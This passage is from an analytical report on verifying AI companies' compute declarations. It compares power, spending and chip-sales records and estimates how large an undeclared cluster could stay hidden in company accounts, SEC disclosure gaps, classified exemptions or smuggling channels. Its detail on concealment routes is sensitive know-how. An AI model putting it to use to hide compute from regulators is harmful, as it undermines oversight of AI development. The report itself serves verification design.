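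Timing explains somewhat more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports compute costs of $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Subtracting the first-half 2025 figure from Reuters' total for that year leaves $5.0 billion for the second half, more than twice the first-half cost. The second quarter of 2026 cost about $5.6 billion, which leaves about $3.4 billion for the first quarter. Around the start of 2026, Anthropic was therefore spending on compute at a rate of roughly $12 billion a year, about half of OpenAI's $24 billion.

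Anthropic's spending should follow its capacity fairly closely. According to Tom's Hardware, the company records compute costs as capacity becomes available, and those costs did not vary with customer demand.

Anthropic's mix of chips also accounts for a little of the gap. About half of its power probably ran Trainium2 chips, which provide around 754 H100e per megawatt. For the rest of its fleet, made up of Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs, Epoch AI uses 977 H100e per megawatt. It estimates Anthropic's total at 1.19 million H100e, with a range of 842,000 to 1.72 million. By that estimate, Anthropic had 68% of OpenAI's compute, compared with 74% of its power.

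| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported cloud spending, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 42% |
| With the prospectus figure for Anthropic | $7.33 billion | $16.3 billion | 45% |
| Yearly spending rate at the end of 2025 | About $12 billion | About $24 billion | About 50% |
| Compute at the end of 2025 | 1.19 million H100e | 1.74 million H100e | 68% |
| Power at the end of 2025 | 1.4 GW | 1.9 GW | 74% |

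The remaining gap, between 50% and 68%, would close if Anthropic paid about a quarter less than OpenAI for each H100e-hour, or roughly $1.18 instead of $1.60. That is plausible because Amazon and Google design their own chips and do not pay Nvidia's margin. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that running Google's newest TPU costs 44% less per hour than running a GB200 of similar speed, although Anthropic pays Google's price rather than its cost.

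OpenAI's estimate of 1.4 GW for Anthropic could also be too high. If Anthropic had paid the same price as OpenAI, its spending would have rented about 880,000 H100e, or 1.0 GW. This is close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range, so spending alone cannot show whether Anthropic had cheaper chips or OpenAI overestimated Anthropic's capacity.

Records of individual sites support the higher figure. The roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips at Amazon's Indiana campus would draw about 610 MW. A second Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 H100e, which would draw about 265 MW if it was all Trainium2. Anthropic was probably the main user of both. If Anthropic had 1.0 GW in total, only about 125 MW would be left for everything else it rented from Amazon and Google, which seems too little. The Mississippi site is the least certain part of this argument, because Epoch AI is less sure that Anthropic was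 its only user.

The two companies also differ in how they count the compute that cloud companies use to sell the two companies' models. Subtracting this capacity, roughly 10% of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100e, would leave Anthropic with about 1.07 million, or 62% of OpenAI's compute. Adding the maximum Microsoft share to OpenAI's total instead would make the ratio 55%. A reviewer should make one of these adjustments before judging either company's figure suspicious.

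### The supply-side total

A reviewer can also start with the number of chips manufacturers sold, assign them to owners, and see how many are left. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to install, and 12 million if they take two.

Nvidia sold more than 13 million of the 20 million. To divide these among its customers, Epoch AI looks for customer shares that fit everything Nvidia has told investors. For most of 2025 Nvidia said that large cloud providers, which Epoch AI takes to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, made up about half of its data-centre revenue. But analysts estimated that the first three together had only 37% in 2024, and Oracle probably had less than 8%. The four companies' combined share must therefore have grown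 by at least five percentage points. Epoch AI attributed about two points each to Amazon and Google and part of the rest to Oracle. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia said that its five largest cloud customers, now including Meta, made up only slightly more than half. Epoch AI lowered all five shares for that quarter until they added up to 53%.

Because the shares have to add up, raising one company's estimate means lowering another's or shrinking the remainder. This prevents some large errors, but it does not show whether the estimate for Amazon or Google is too high. Individual sites provide a rough check. Oracle's share of 7–8% implies that it bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first nine months of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about 250,000 were at Abilene by September. Oracle has other customers, so it is plausible that half of its purchases went to Abilene, but a third or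 two thirds would also be plausible.

The five hyperscalers own around 60% of Nvidia's compute. CoreWeave has about 6%, xAI at least 3%, and Chinese customers who bought through official channels about 3%. Roughly a quarter, or more than 3 million H100e, has no listed owner.

Most of this unlisted compute is probably not secret. Epoch AI thinks the owners are mainly neoclouds such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, along with research laboratories and companies that buy their own chips. Tesla, for example, has disclosed 120,000 H100e. National AI projects outside the United States made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies own most of these projects. The category also includes chips smuggled to China.

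In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's data to estimate how much capacity could be hidden. Of 20.2 million chips of all makes, they count 15.7 million as traced to a named company and 1.12 million as Chinese, which leaves 3.36 million. They expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for", and treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

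The bound depends heavily on a judgement about how many of the 3.36 million have ordinary owners. Its units also need converting, because Epoch AI counts H100e rather than physical chips. A million H100e would be about 395,000 GB200s. Since the unlisted amount is what remains after subtracting everyone else's share, errors in the other estimates carry over to it. If the hyperscalers' true share of Nvidia's compute were 55% rather than 60%, the remainder would grow by at least 650,000 H100e.

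The supply total is an even weaker check on how much compute a company uses. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100e, 38% of the 16 million in operation. The rest has many other uses, including other companies' models and advertising systems. OpenAI could have understated its use by a million H100e and the world total would still look plausible.

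A government could make the supply-side check much stronger by demanding sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that national authorities collect several years of records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. The authorities would then compare the buyers' names with the clusters that companies had declared. They would need the server makers' records because Nvidia often sells to those companies first, and nobody can trace each server's destination from Nvidia's revenue figures. Officials could then replace the estimated shares with actual deliveries, although they would still have to track resales.

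### The detection limit

The detection limit is the largest amount a company could omit from its declaration while staying within the reviewer's range. If the reviewer's central estimate is correct, the company could declare as little as the bottom of the range, so the limit is the central estimate minus the bottom. The table applies this to Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025.

| Company | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Top ÷ bottom | Detection limit (H100e) |
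|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 781,000 | 758,000–805,000 | 1.06 | 23,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 | 1.3 | 48,000 |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.8 | 490,000 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 | 350,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 | 570,000 |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 | 390,000 |

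OpenAI's limit of 490,000 H100e equals about 194,000 GB200s, which would draw 405 MW. That is nearly ten clusters of the size that Executive Order 14110 required companies to report. CoreWeave's limit equals about 9,000 GB200s, or roughly twice as many if its true error is 6%.

These limits assume that the power and chip counts behind the ranges were truthfully reported. If OpenAI had understated its power, the range would move down with the false figure, and its spending would be the main independent record. The bottom of the spending range is 30% below its centre, so OpenAI could have left out about half a million H100e before the spending looked inconsistent. For CoreWeave, the remaining check would be revenue, which may not reflect most of a quarter's new chips until the following quarter.

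A second record helps only modestly. If the errors in OpenAI's power and spending estimates were independent, a reviewer could average the logarithms of the two estimates, as in the capex example, weighting each by the inverse of its squared error. This would give about 1.70 million H100e, with a range of roughly 1.36 to 2.13 million. The limit would fall from 490,000 to about 340,000 H100e, which is still the size of a very large data centre. Averaging is also only appropriate once the reviewer has accepted the declaration, since it uses the declared power as an input.

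Regulators would also have to accept some false alarms. One honest declaration in ten falls outside a 90% range, so a regulator testing 20 honest companies should expect about two to look suspicious. A wider range would reduce false alarms but let larger omissions go undetected.

Errors may not cancel across companies either. Epoch AI warns that its ranges are partly correlated, because an error in Nvidia's total sales would shift the estimates for several companies in the same direction. For the five AI developers in the table, the combined limit would be about 0.9 million H100e if their errors were independent, but close to 1.9 million if they were fully correlated.

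Evidence from outside the accounts, such as satellite images and power permits, can reveal a large site that a total would not show. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found company announcements that did not match activity on the ground.

### The disclosures that narrow the range most

Chip counts by model narrow the range most, because they remove the need to convert power or dollars. For example, SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 site near Memphis had 200,000 H100-generation GPUs and 30,000 Blackwells at the end of 2025, or about 276,000 H100e. The first 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2 add 278,000. Epoch AI takes these counts largely from company statements, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether another 110,000 GPUs had started running by 31 December, which a count with an exact date would settle.

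Power is the next most useful item, provided the company defines it. Epoch AI multiplies OpenAI's declared power by a factor between 0.73 and 1.05 to allow for the chance that OpenAI meant facility power. Specifying "IT power" would remove most of the low end of that range. Disclosing the mix of chips would remove more uncertainty, because the estimate also depends on the installation delay and the power drawn by networking and other equipment around the servers. If OpenAI published enough to reduce the error to CoreWeave's 3%, its detection limit would fall from 490,000 H100e to about 52,000.

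For Google and Meta, the most useful figure would be the percentage of their computing power that goes to each use. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e, with a range of 4.25 to 5.85 million, and that about 69% of it was running. It then has to guess the share that went to DeepMind, which it puts between 32% and 67%. An exact count of Google's chips would not narrow that twofold range. Google has said that about half its AI compute serves its cloud business, but some of that half runs DeepMind's models for business customers. Meta said only that most of its 2025 capex would go to its core business, which is an even looser guide to how it divides its chips.

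Quarterly spending figures are much more useful than yearly totals when a company is growing quickly. Epoch AI had only yearly totals when it estimated that Anthropic was spending $3.58 billion a year at the end of 2024. The later filing implies that Anthropic spent about $0.94 billion in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.39 billion in the second. Extending that growth back to the start of the year gives a rate of roughly $3.1 billion a year, while the first-quarter average gives $3.8 billion. The original estimate was therefore about right, but two quarterly figures would have considerably narrowed its range of $2.7–4.5 billion.

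A regulator would need spending figures, although spending converts to chips less precisely than power does. Chip counts and power figures usually come from the company making the declaration, while its payments also appear in its suppliers' accounts. A company that omitted 50,000 GB200s from its chip count and their 105 MW from its power figure would pass a test that compared only those two figures. If it rented those chips at $3 an hour each, it would pay about $1.3 billion a year, and to hide them it would also have to omit that spending from its accounts or describe it as something else.

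## Whether a large hidden programme must show up in company accounts

A company that leaves a cluster out of its declaration still has to pay for it, so the cost should appear in somebody's accounts. In its strongest form, this argument has five premises:

1. A frontier-scale AI programme costs billions of dollars.
2. At least one company that publishes accounts pays or receives that money.
3. That company has to disclose the amount.
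4. The disclosure is detailed enough for a reader to identify the programme.
5. The accounts are true.

If all five assumptions are true, anyone who reads enough filings will find the programme. Splitting a cluster among 20 ordinary-looking buildings may hide it from satellites, but the chips cost the same, and consolidated accounts combine all 20 bills. The seller also records the sale, so falsifying the buyer's books does not change the seller's record. Filings stay public, so a reviewer who gets a tip in 2028 can check the accounts for 2026.

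But the conclusion depends on all five premises. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%.

### Who relies on the money trail

Verification researchers usually make a weaker claim. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start looking for a covert project's money trail within a year. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements, only two of which included financial intelligence. They class it as a way to track new chips, not to find hidden data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that governments use financial intelligence to detect chip rentals or hiring by organisations they already suspect.

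Several proposals borrow from anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes extending these identity checks to companies that rent out computing power. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a forum post, proposes combining public records of shell companies, hardware purchases, shipments, building permits, electricity use and job advertisements to detect hidden data centres and training runs. Its author calls the idea "still very raw".

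Banks see individual payments and report them privately to the government, so their evidence, unlike published accounts, does not depend on what a company has to disclose. The forum post's system would connect records as anti-money-laundering investigators do, but without the banks' access to payments.

Bank reports are also limited because they depend on a payment looking unusual. A $2 billion order for servers would stand out if it came from an unknown company, but not if Meta placed it. Wasil and colleagues name shell companies as the obvious way to evade financial intelligence. The US Treasury issued a rule in 2022 that required companies to report their real owners, but in March 2025 it exempted companies formed in the United States.

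### What a 100,000-H100e cluster costs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats clusters above 100,000 H100e as hard to hide, so that is a useful size to test. Such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold in California's law, in about a month if its chips reached about a third of their rated 16-bit speed. It would have only about 6% of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025.

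The same proposal puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in mid-2025, so 100,000 H100s would cost $3.1 billion. About 39,500 of the newer GB200s would provide the same capacity for $1.2–2.0 billion at 2025 prices, or $1.4–2.4 billion if prices have risen by 20% since. They would draw 83 MW of IT power. At $8–13 million per megawatt, the range of debt at Anthropic's five sites, the data centre would add $0.7–1.1 billion. The GB200 cluster, including the data centre, would cost roughly $2–3.5 billion.

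The table scales this cost up and down and compares it with the companies' capex forecasts, using the midpoint where a company gave a range.

| Hidden cluster | Rough cost | Share of Amazon's 2026 capex | Share of Meta's 2026 capex | Share of Oracle's capex, year to May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | $0.2–0.35 billion | 0.1–0.2% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.2–0.4% |
| 100,000 H100e | $2–3.5 billion | 0.9–1.6% | 1.4–2.5% | 2.2–3.8% |
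| 1 million H100e | $20–35 billion | 9–16% | 14–25% | 22–38% |

A cluster of 100,000 H100e costs billions of dollars, a small amount for its most likely owners. It would have taken 3% to 5% of Meta's capex in 2025, and spreading the purchase over two years would halve the yearly share. Hiding such a cluster has become easier as budgets have grown.

Renting can bring the cost well below a billion dollars. A month-long run of 10^26 operations would use about 80 million H100e-hours, which would cost $70 million at $0.87 an hour or $156 million at $1.95. A buyer who wanted so much capacity for only one month would probably pay more, but even at three times the higher price the run would cost less than half a billion dollars. The first premise therefore holds for a programme that owns its chips or uses them for years, but not for one that needs only one large run.

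Company accounts cannot reveal breaches of some of the limits that researchers have proposed. One proposed international agreement would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100e. A cluster of that size would cost $500,000, which is too little to notice in a large company's accounts because they usually give figures in millions.

### How little some companies have to publish

Most US companies never file accounts with the SEC. About 4,700 companies are listed on US exchanges, down from roughly 7,800 in 1997, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). A private company that sells shares to investors usually files only a short notice, Form D, which names its executives and directors and gives the amount raised. The company does not have to report how it spent the money. Anthropic could legally keep most of its compute contracts private until it decided to sell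 shares to the public.

Some countries require more disclosure than the United States. British private companies, for example, file yearly accounts that anyone can read, so a programme run through a British subsidiary would leave a fuller record than one run through a private company in Delaware.

A private builder also has to buy from suppliers. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and that suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal hidden sites. The private documents would probably help more, because the chips for the 100,000-H100e cluster would account for about 1% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue, and Nvidia would not have to report the order separately.

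Contracts filed with the SEC are another possible source of evidence, but a hyperscaler probably would not have to file a $2 billion server order, because it is ordinary business. A smaller company might have to file the contract if its business substantially depended on it, but could redact the confidential terms. Since 2019 companies have not needed the SEC's permission for such redactions, although the SEC can ask to see the full text.

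A reviewer most needs to know a contract's price and number of chips, but companies have ordinary commercial reasons to redact both. A redaction is therefore poor evidence that a company is hiding a programme. The unredacted parts can still help, because they normally name the two parties and may name the site.

US companies still have to report every quarter, but this may change. In May, the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies file a half-yearly report, Form 10-S, instead of the quarterly Form 10-Q. In late November, A&O Shearman still described this as a proposal and, based on the SEC's agenda, expected final rules in early 2027. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reports that a group of Wharton professors think the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

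Half-yearly reports would make it harder to date new capacity. Meta's capex rose by more than half between the first and second quarters of 2026, and a half-yearly report would have given only the sum. CoreWeave's first-quarter revenue provides a check on the chips it installed late in 2025. A six-month total would have been a weaker check because it would include revenue from chips added during the spring. Companies could still publish quarterly results, and many probably would because investors expect them.

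### Classified information and secret directives

Rule 0-6 under the Securities Exchange Act (*Disclosure detrimental to the national defense or foreign policy*, Code of Federal Regulations) bars US companies from including information classified by executive order in any report or registration statement. The rule dates from 1968 and overrides every other disclosure requirement. Before filing, the company must show the material to the responsible agency. It then replaces the omitted material with a statement from the agency that the information is classified or that a decision is pending. Rule 171 applies the same wording to prospectuses.

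Rule 0-6 makes it easier to hide a classified programme's details than its cost. If Microsoft built a classified cluster, it could not describe the site, but its reported capex would still include the spending unless the government had classified the total as well. Anyone who saw an agency's statement that information was classified would know something was missing, but a company needs no such statement for an item it never had to disclose separately. A hyperscaler would rarely have to disclose a cluster that made up 1% of its capex.

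Defence contractors' accounts are a good guide to how much companies disclose about secret programmes. In July 2025 Lockheed Martin reported a $950 million loss on a classified programme in its aeronautics business. Investors learned the amount and the division because the loss affected the company's profits, but they did not learn what Lockheed was building. A classified AI cluster that stayed within its budget might not lead to even that much disclosure.

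Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act requires companies to keep internal books that reflect their transactions accurately "in reasonable detail", and to maintain internal controls over spending. Section 13(b)(3), which the Federal Reserve reproduces in full, lifts both duties from anyone who acts on a specific written directive from the head of a national-security agency. The agency head needs presidential authority to issue the directive, which expires after a year unless renewed in writing. Each October the agency must send a summary of its directives to the House and Senate intelligence committees. Congress adopted the exemption in 1977 so that companies could protect secrets without breaking its new record-keeping law.

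The exemption attracted attention in 2006, when President George W. Bush used the White House's *Memorandum of May 5, 2006* (2006) to give John Negroponte, the director of national intelligence, the power to authorise such directives. *Intelligence Czar Can Waive SEC Rules* (Kopecki, 2006) described this as a power to excuse companies from their usual accounting and disclosure obligations, but the statute is narrower. It removes the duties in section 13(b)(2) and leaves in place the separate duty to file annual and quarterly reports. The ban on knowingly falsifying books is in a different paragraph, so on a plain reading it still applies.

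Nobody has publicly confirmed that a company has used the exemption. Kopecki identified no company that had, and the White House declined to say whether any president had granted an exemption. She told Marketplace's *Negroponte given power to waive SEC rules* (2006) that the public might never find out, because the law requires disclosure only to the intelligence committees. John Coffee, a securities-law professor at Columbia University, suggested to Kopecki that a contractor might use the exemption to hide spending on a secret plant.

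A secret data centre would fit Coffee's example well, but a hyperscaler might not need the exemption. It could accurately record the purchase as servers and buildings without revealing anything about the project. The exemption would be more useful to a small listed company, where $2 billion of unexplained spending would attract questions.

### Totals that do not identify a programme

Accounting rules require companies to report material information, which is what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Auditors often start with about 5% of pre-tax profit when deciding whether an error is material, then consider other circumstances. A total that includes a hidden cluster contains no error if the cluster is recorded correctly. If Meta bought and recorded the 100,000-H100e cluster this way, the unfinished data centre and its servers would make up 3% to 6% of its $61.02 billion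 of construction in progress, and Meta's auditor would have no reason to object.

Ordinary uncertainty in the published figures is often as large as the cluster's cost. For example, the low and high ends of Meta's 2026 capex forecast are $10 billion apart, enough to pay for three to five such clusters.

Sellers' accounts might also fail to reveal a hidden programme, because a seller has to report what a customer paid only if that customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, and it can leave the customer unnamed. The whole federal government counts as one customer for this purpose, so splitting a programme among several agencies would not avoid the threshold.

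Whether a contract reaches 10% of the seller's revenue depends mainly on the seller's size. Renting 100,000 H100e for a year would cost $0.76–1.7 billion at the two hourly prices used above. CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 was $5.1 billion, so the threshold was about $510 million and CoreWeave would have had to report the customer. By the third quarter of 2026 its annualised revenue was almost $15 billion, which raised the threshold to about $1.5 billion, above most of that price range.

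The CIA's cloud contract with Amazon, signed in 2013, is a practical test. It was worth up to $600 million over ten years, or about $60 million a year if the agency spent evenly. At that rate, it would have provided about 0.08% of Amazon's 2013 revenue of $74.5 billion. Amazon did not report cloud revenue separately until 2015. Its 2013 accounts included it in a category called "Other", together with advertising and credit-card agreements.

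Even the AWS revenue that Amazon later reported would not have revealed its contract with the CIA. AWS earned about $3.1 billion in 2013, and the CIA's share would have been around 2%. The public learned the details from the press and from a legal challenge by IBM, a losing bidder. A large AI programme would now cost far more than that contract, which was for general computing services. But Amazon's revenue has grown too, and a government customer could pay it tens of billions of dollars a year without reaching 10% of the total.

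Chip sellers' accounts have another gap because, as Epoch AI notes, the immediate customer can be a server assembler. If an assembler sold servers to a hidden programme, Nvidia's accounts would record the chip revenue as a sale to the assembler.

### Whether the accounts are true

Most large listed companies probably report their spending totals accurately, because lying about them is difficult and legally risky. Auditors compare the yearly accounts with bank records and supplier invoices. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify each periodic report, and either can face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. Section 13(b)(5) of the US Securities Exchange Act also forbids knowingly falsifying a company's books.

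Employees also have a financial reason to report fraud. Wasil and colleagues explain that the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions that result from their information. In 2016 three whistleblowers exposed the misuse of customers' money at the investment bank Merrill Lynch. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million.

However, the SEC only rewards reports of securities violations, and a hidden cluster may not involve one. An employee who knew that a data centre was accurately recorded in the company's accounts but missing from a treaty declaration would have no securities violation to report. Under an AI agreement, governments would need a separate whistleblower programme with its own protection and rewards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that such programmes would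 produce useful information about hidden chip stockpiles, especially if many people are already worried about AI.

Audited accounts can be wrong by as much as a large cluster costs. In 2002 the telecoms company WorldCom admitted recording $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as capital expenditure over five quarters. Its external auditor had approved the 2001 accounts, and WorldCom's own internal auditors discovered the fraud. The case is old and extreme, and it led to stricter rules.

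Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, is a more recent example. In 2020 the SEC found that Supermicro had recorded revenue too early between 2015 and 2017, in some cases for goods sent to warehouses but not yet to customers. The company paid a $17.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. In October 2024 its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned and said it could no longer rely on management's statements. A special committee of the board found no evidence of misconduct by management. A new auditor approved the accounts in February 2025 but concluded that the company's internal controls were inadequate.

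None of this amounted to a hidden cluster. Recording revenue early would lead an analyst to count chips in the wrong quarter, but the error would mostly disappear over several years. Ernst & Young's resignation also counts in favour of the audit system, because Supermicro had to announce it and investors could react.

A case involving diverted chips is more worrying for anyone trying to find out who owns them. Epoch AI reports that US prosecutors have indicted several Supermicro employees, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to an intermediary that sent the servers on to China. That sum would buy 50,000 to 83,000 GPUs at $30,000 to $50,000 each. Even if Supermicro recorded the correct price and immediate buyer for every sale, a reviewer who relied on its books would have identified the wrong owner.

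Some checks on accounts may weaken. Auditors of larger companies must currently give a separate opinion on internal controls, the systems meant to prevent false entries. In May 2026 the SEC proposed limiting this requirement to companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares and five years of SEC reporting, according to Seyfarth's *Less Is More?* (2026). The SEC estimates that about 81% of reporting companies would not meet those conditions.

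The five-year condition would matter most for AI, because several large owners and users of chips listed only recently. CoreWeave, which listed in March 2025, would not need the opinion until about 2030, however large it became. Auditors would still check these companies' annual accounts, but would have less reason to test how well they control their spending.

### The size at which a programme would stand out

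The size at which a hidden programme stands out in company accounts depends on what else its owner buys. The estimates below assume that the accounts are accurate and that the owner has declared a figure for its compute, since a reviewer needs that figure to compare with the spending.

| Owner | Smallest hidden programme likely to stand out | What limits the test |
|---|---|---|
| Listed neocloud the size of CoreWeave at the end of 2025 | About 50,000 H100e | Errors of about 6% in the estimate of its fleet |
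| Hyperscaler with Meta's 2026 budget | About 750,000 H100e bought in one year | Uncertainty about prices and the share of capex spent on AI chips |
| Private company | No fixed size | Whatever its lenders, landlords and suppliers publish |

The hyperscaler figure comes from the earlier conversion of Meta's 2025 capex, in which Meta could have omitted nearly 500,000 H100e and stayed within the range. Its 2026 capex will be almost twice as large. Even if chips cost 20% more, the omission could grow to about 750,000 H100e, or about 43% of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025. That much compute would cost $15–26 billion. For hyperscalers, the argument that a hidden programme must show up in company accounts therefore fails for a single large cluster and holds only for a programme comparable to a leading AI developer's.

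CoreWeave's accounts are a much better test because almost everything the company buys is for AI computing. Adding 50,000 H100e would cost it $1.0–1.8 billion, or about a third to just over half of its $3.1 billion loan in May 2026. A cluster that CoreWeave kept for its own use would earn no revenue, so a reviewer would have to look for it in the company's property and debt. CoreWeave's rapid growth makes such a cluster harder to find, because a 6% error corresponds to more chips every year.

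These limits apply to each company separately. Five hyperscalers that each concealed 100,000 H100e could together hide 500,000, although they would have to coordinate the work and keep many more people quiet. A state that built with its own agencies and suppliers might not involve any company that publishes accounts.

Accounts are more useful once a reviewer has found a suspicious site by other means. Epoch AI estimates the power, compute and capital cost of individual data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. If such an estimate put an undeclared site at $3 billion, a regulator could ask the owner which accounting entries make up that sum, and the owner's auditor could check them against invoices. The owner would then have to produce records for a particular building, which it did not have to do when it published its totals.

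## Chips and programmes outside the reach of financial disclosure

A regulator can get reliable accounting records for a suspicious building only if its owner keeps them and has to hand them over. For part of the world's AI computing capacity, whoever pays for the final use does not publish detailed accounts. Intermediaries resell chips to buyers in China, many Chinese and Gulf organisations publish little, and governments can pay for secret programmes themselves.

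### Why a seller's accounts can be correct

If a manufacturer delivers a $300,000 server to a cloud company in Southeast Asia and collects the money, it records $300,000 in revenue. Its accounts stay correct even if the cloud company sends the server to China a month later. The server's destination matters for export law, but the manufacturer keeps what it knows about the destination in unpublished compliance files.

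The supply chain is often longer, because there may be a server assembler between Nvidia and the cloud company. The sale that took the chips to China should appear only in the cloud company's books, and that company may be private and foreign.

### Estimates of smuggling to China

The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100e into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese buyers have officially purchased about 400,000 H100e of Nvidia chips since 2022, so China may have obtained more through smuggling than through legal purchases.

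Epoch AI combines two models to estimate how much compute has been smuggled into China. The diversion model starts from cases that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, which total about 282,000 H100e. Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, account for almost 90% of that. Epoch AI reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China. It then divides the result by about 25%, the share of smuggling it thinks has come to light.

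The estimated total depends heavily on the share of smuggling that has come to light. A rough calculation that counts three quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others gives about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which reduces this to 153,000. If 25% of smuggling has come to light, the true total would be about 610,000, compared with 1.5 million at 10% and 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI based its 25% on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling.

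The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Epoch AI took this approach from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), which found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces and called its own data patchy and likely unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the CNAS figure to 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs such information to learn how buyers get around its controls.

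| Estimate | Period | Central (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, diversion model | 2024–2025 | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale model | 2024–2025 | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 2024–2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| CNAS, converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |

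The agreement between these estimates only weakly confirms them, because three of them build on CNAS. The combined range also looks too narrow. Its lower end is above the lower end of both models, because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two, and high draws from one often offset low draws from the other. This averaging is reasonable if the models' errors are independent, but both rely on investigative reporting, and Epoch AI thinks some of the same chips probably appear in both.

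### The Supermicro indictment

The largest alleged case is the diversion of Supermicro's servers. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and director of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a Southeast Asian intermediary company bought $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. At least $510 million of them allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025.

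Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and goes on trial in March 2027, and Chang was a fugitive when the indictment became public. The allegations against both remain unproven. Taiwan has also indicted nine people over server exports, reportedly including an Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

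Supermicro says that it is not a defendant and that the case has not affected its operations. It dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, told investors that the company was a victim. In August 2026 the board finished an internal inquiry, which found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme or that the company's published accounts were unreliable. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) describes the inquiry as short on detail.

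The finding about the accounts could be correct even if every allegation is true, because Supermicro would have recorded genuine sales to the intermediary. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the intermediary accounted for 5% of Supermicro's revenue in 2024 and 2025, half the 10% threshold for reporting a major customer.

Supermicro's earlier inquiry, in 2024, reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, although according to the indictment the scheme was already under way. A review that samples a few transactions can easily miss one customer among many, especially if the customer's paperwork names it as the end user.

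### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company and Nvidia partner, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg finding cited by Epoch AI. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at sites Nvidia had not counted, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

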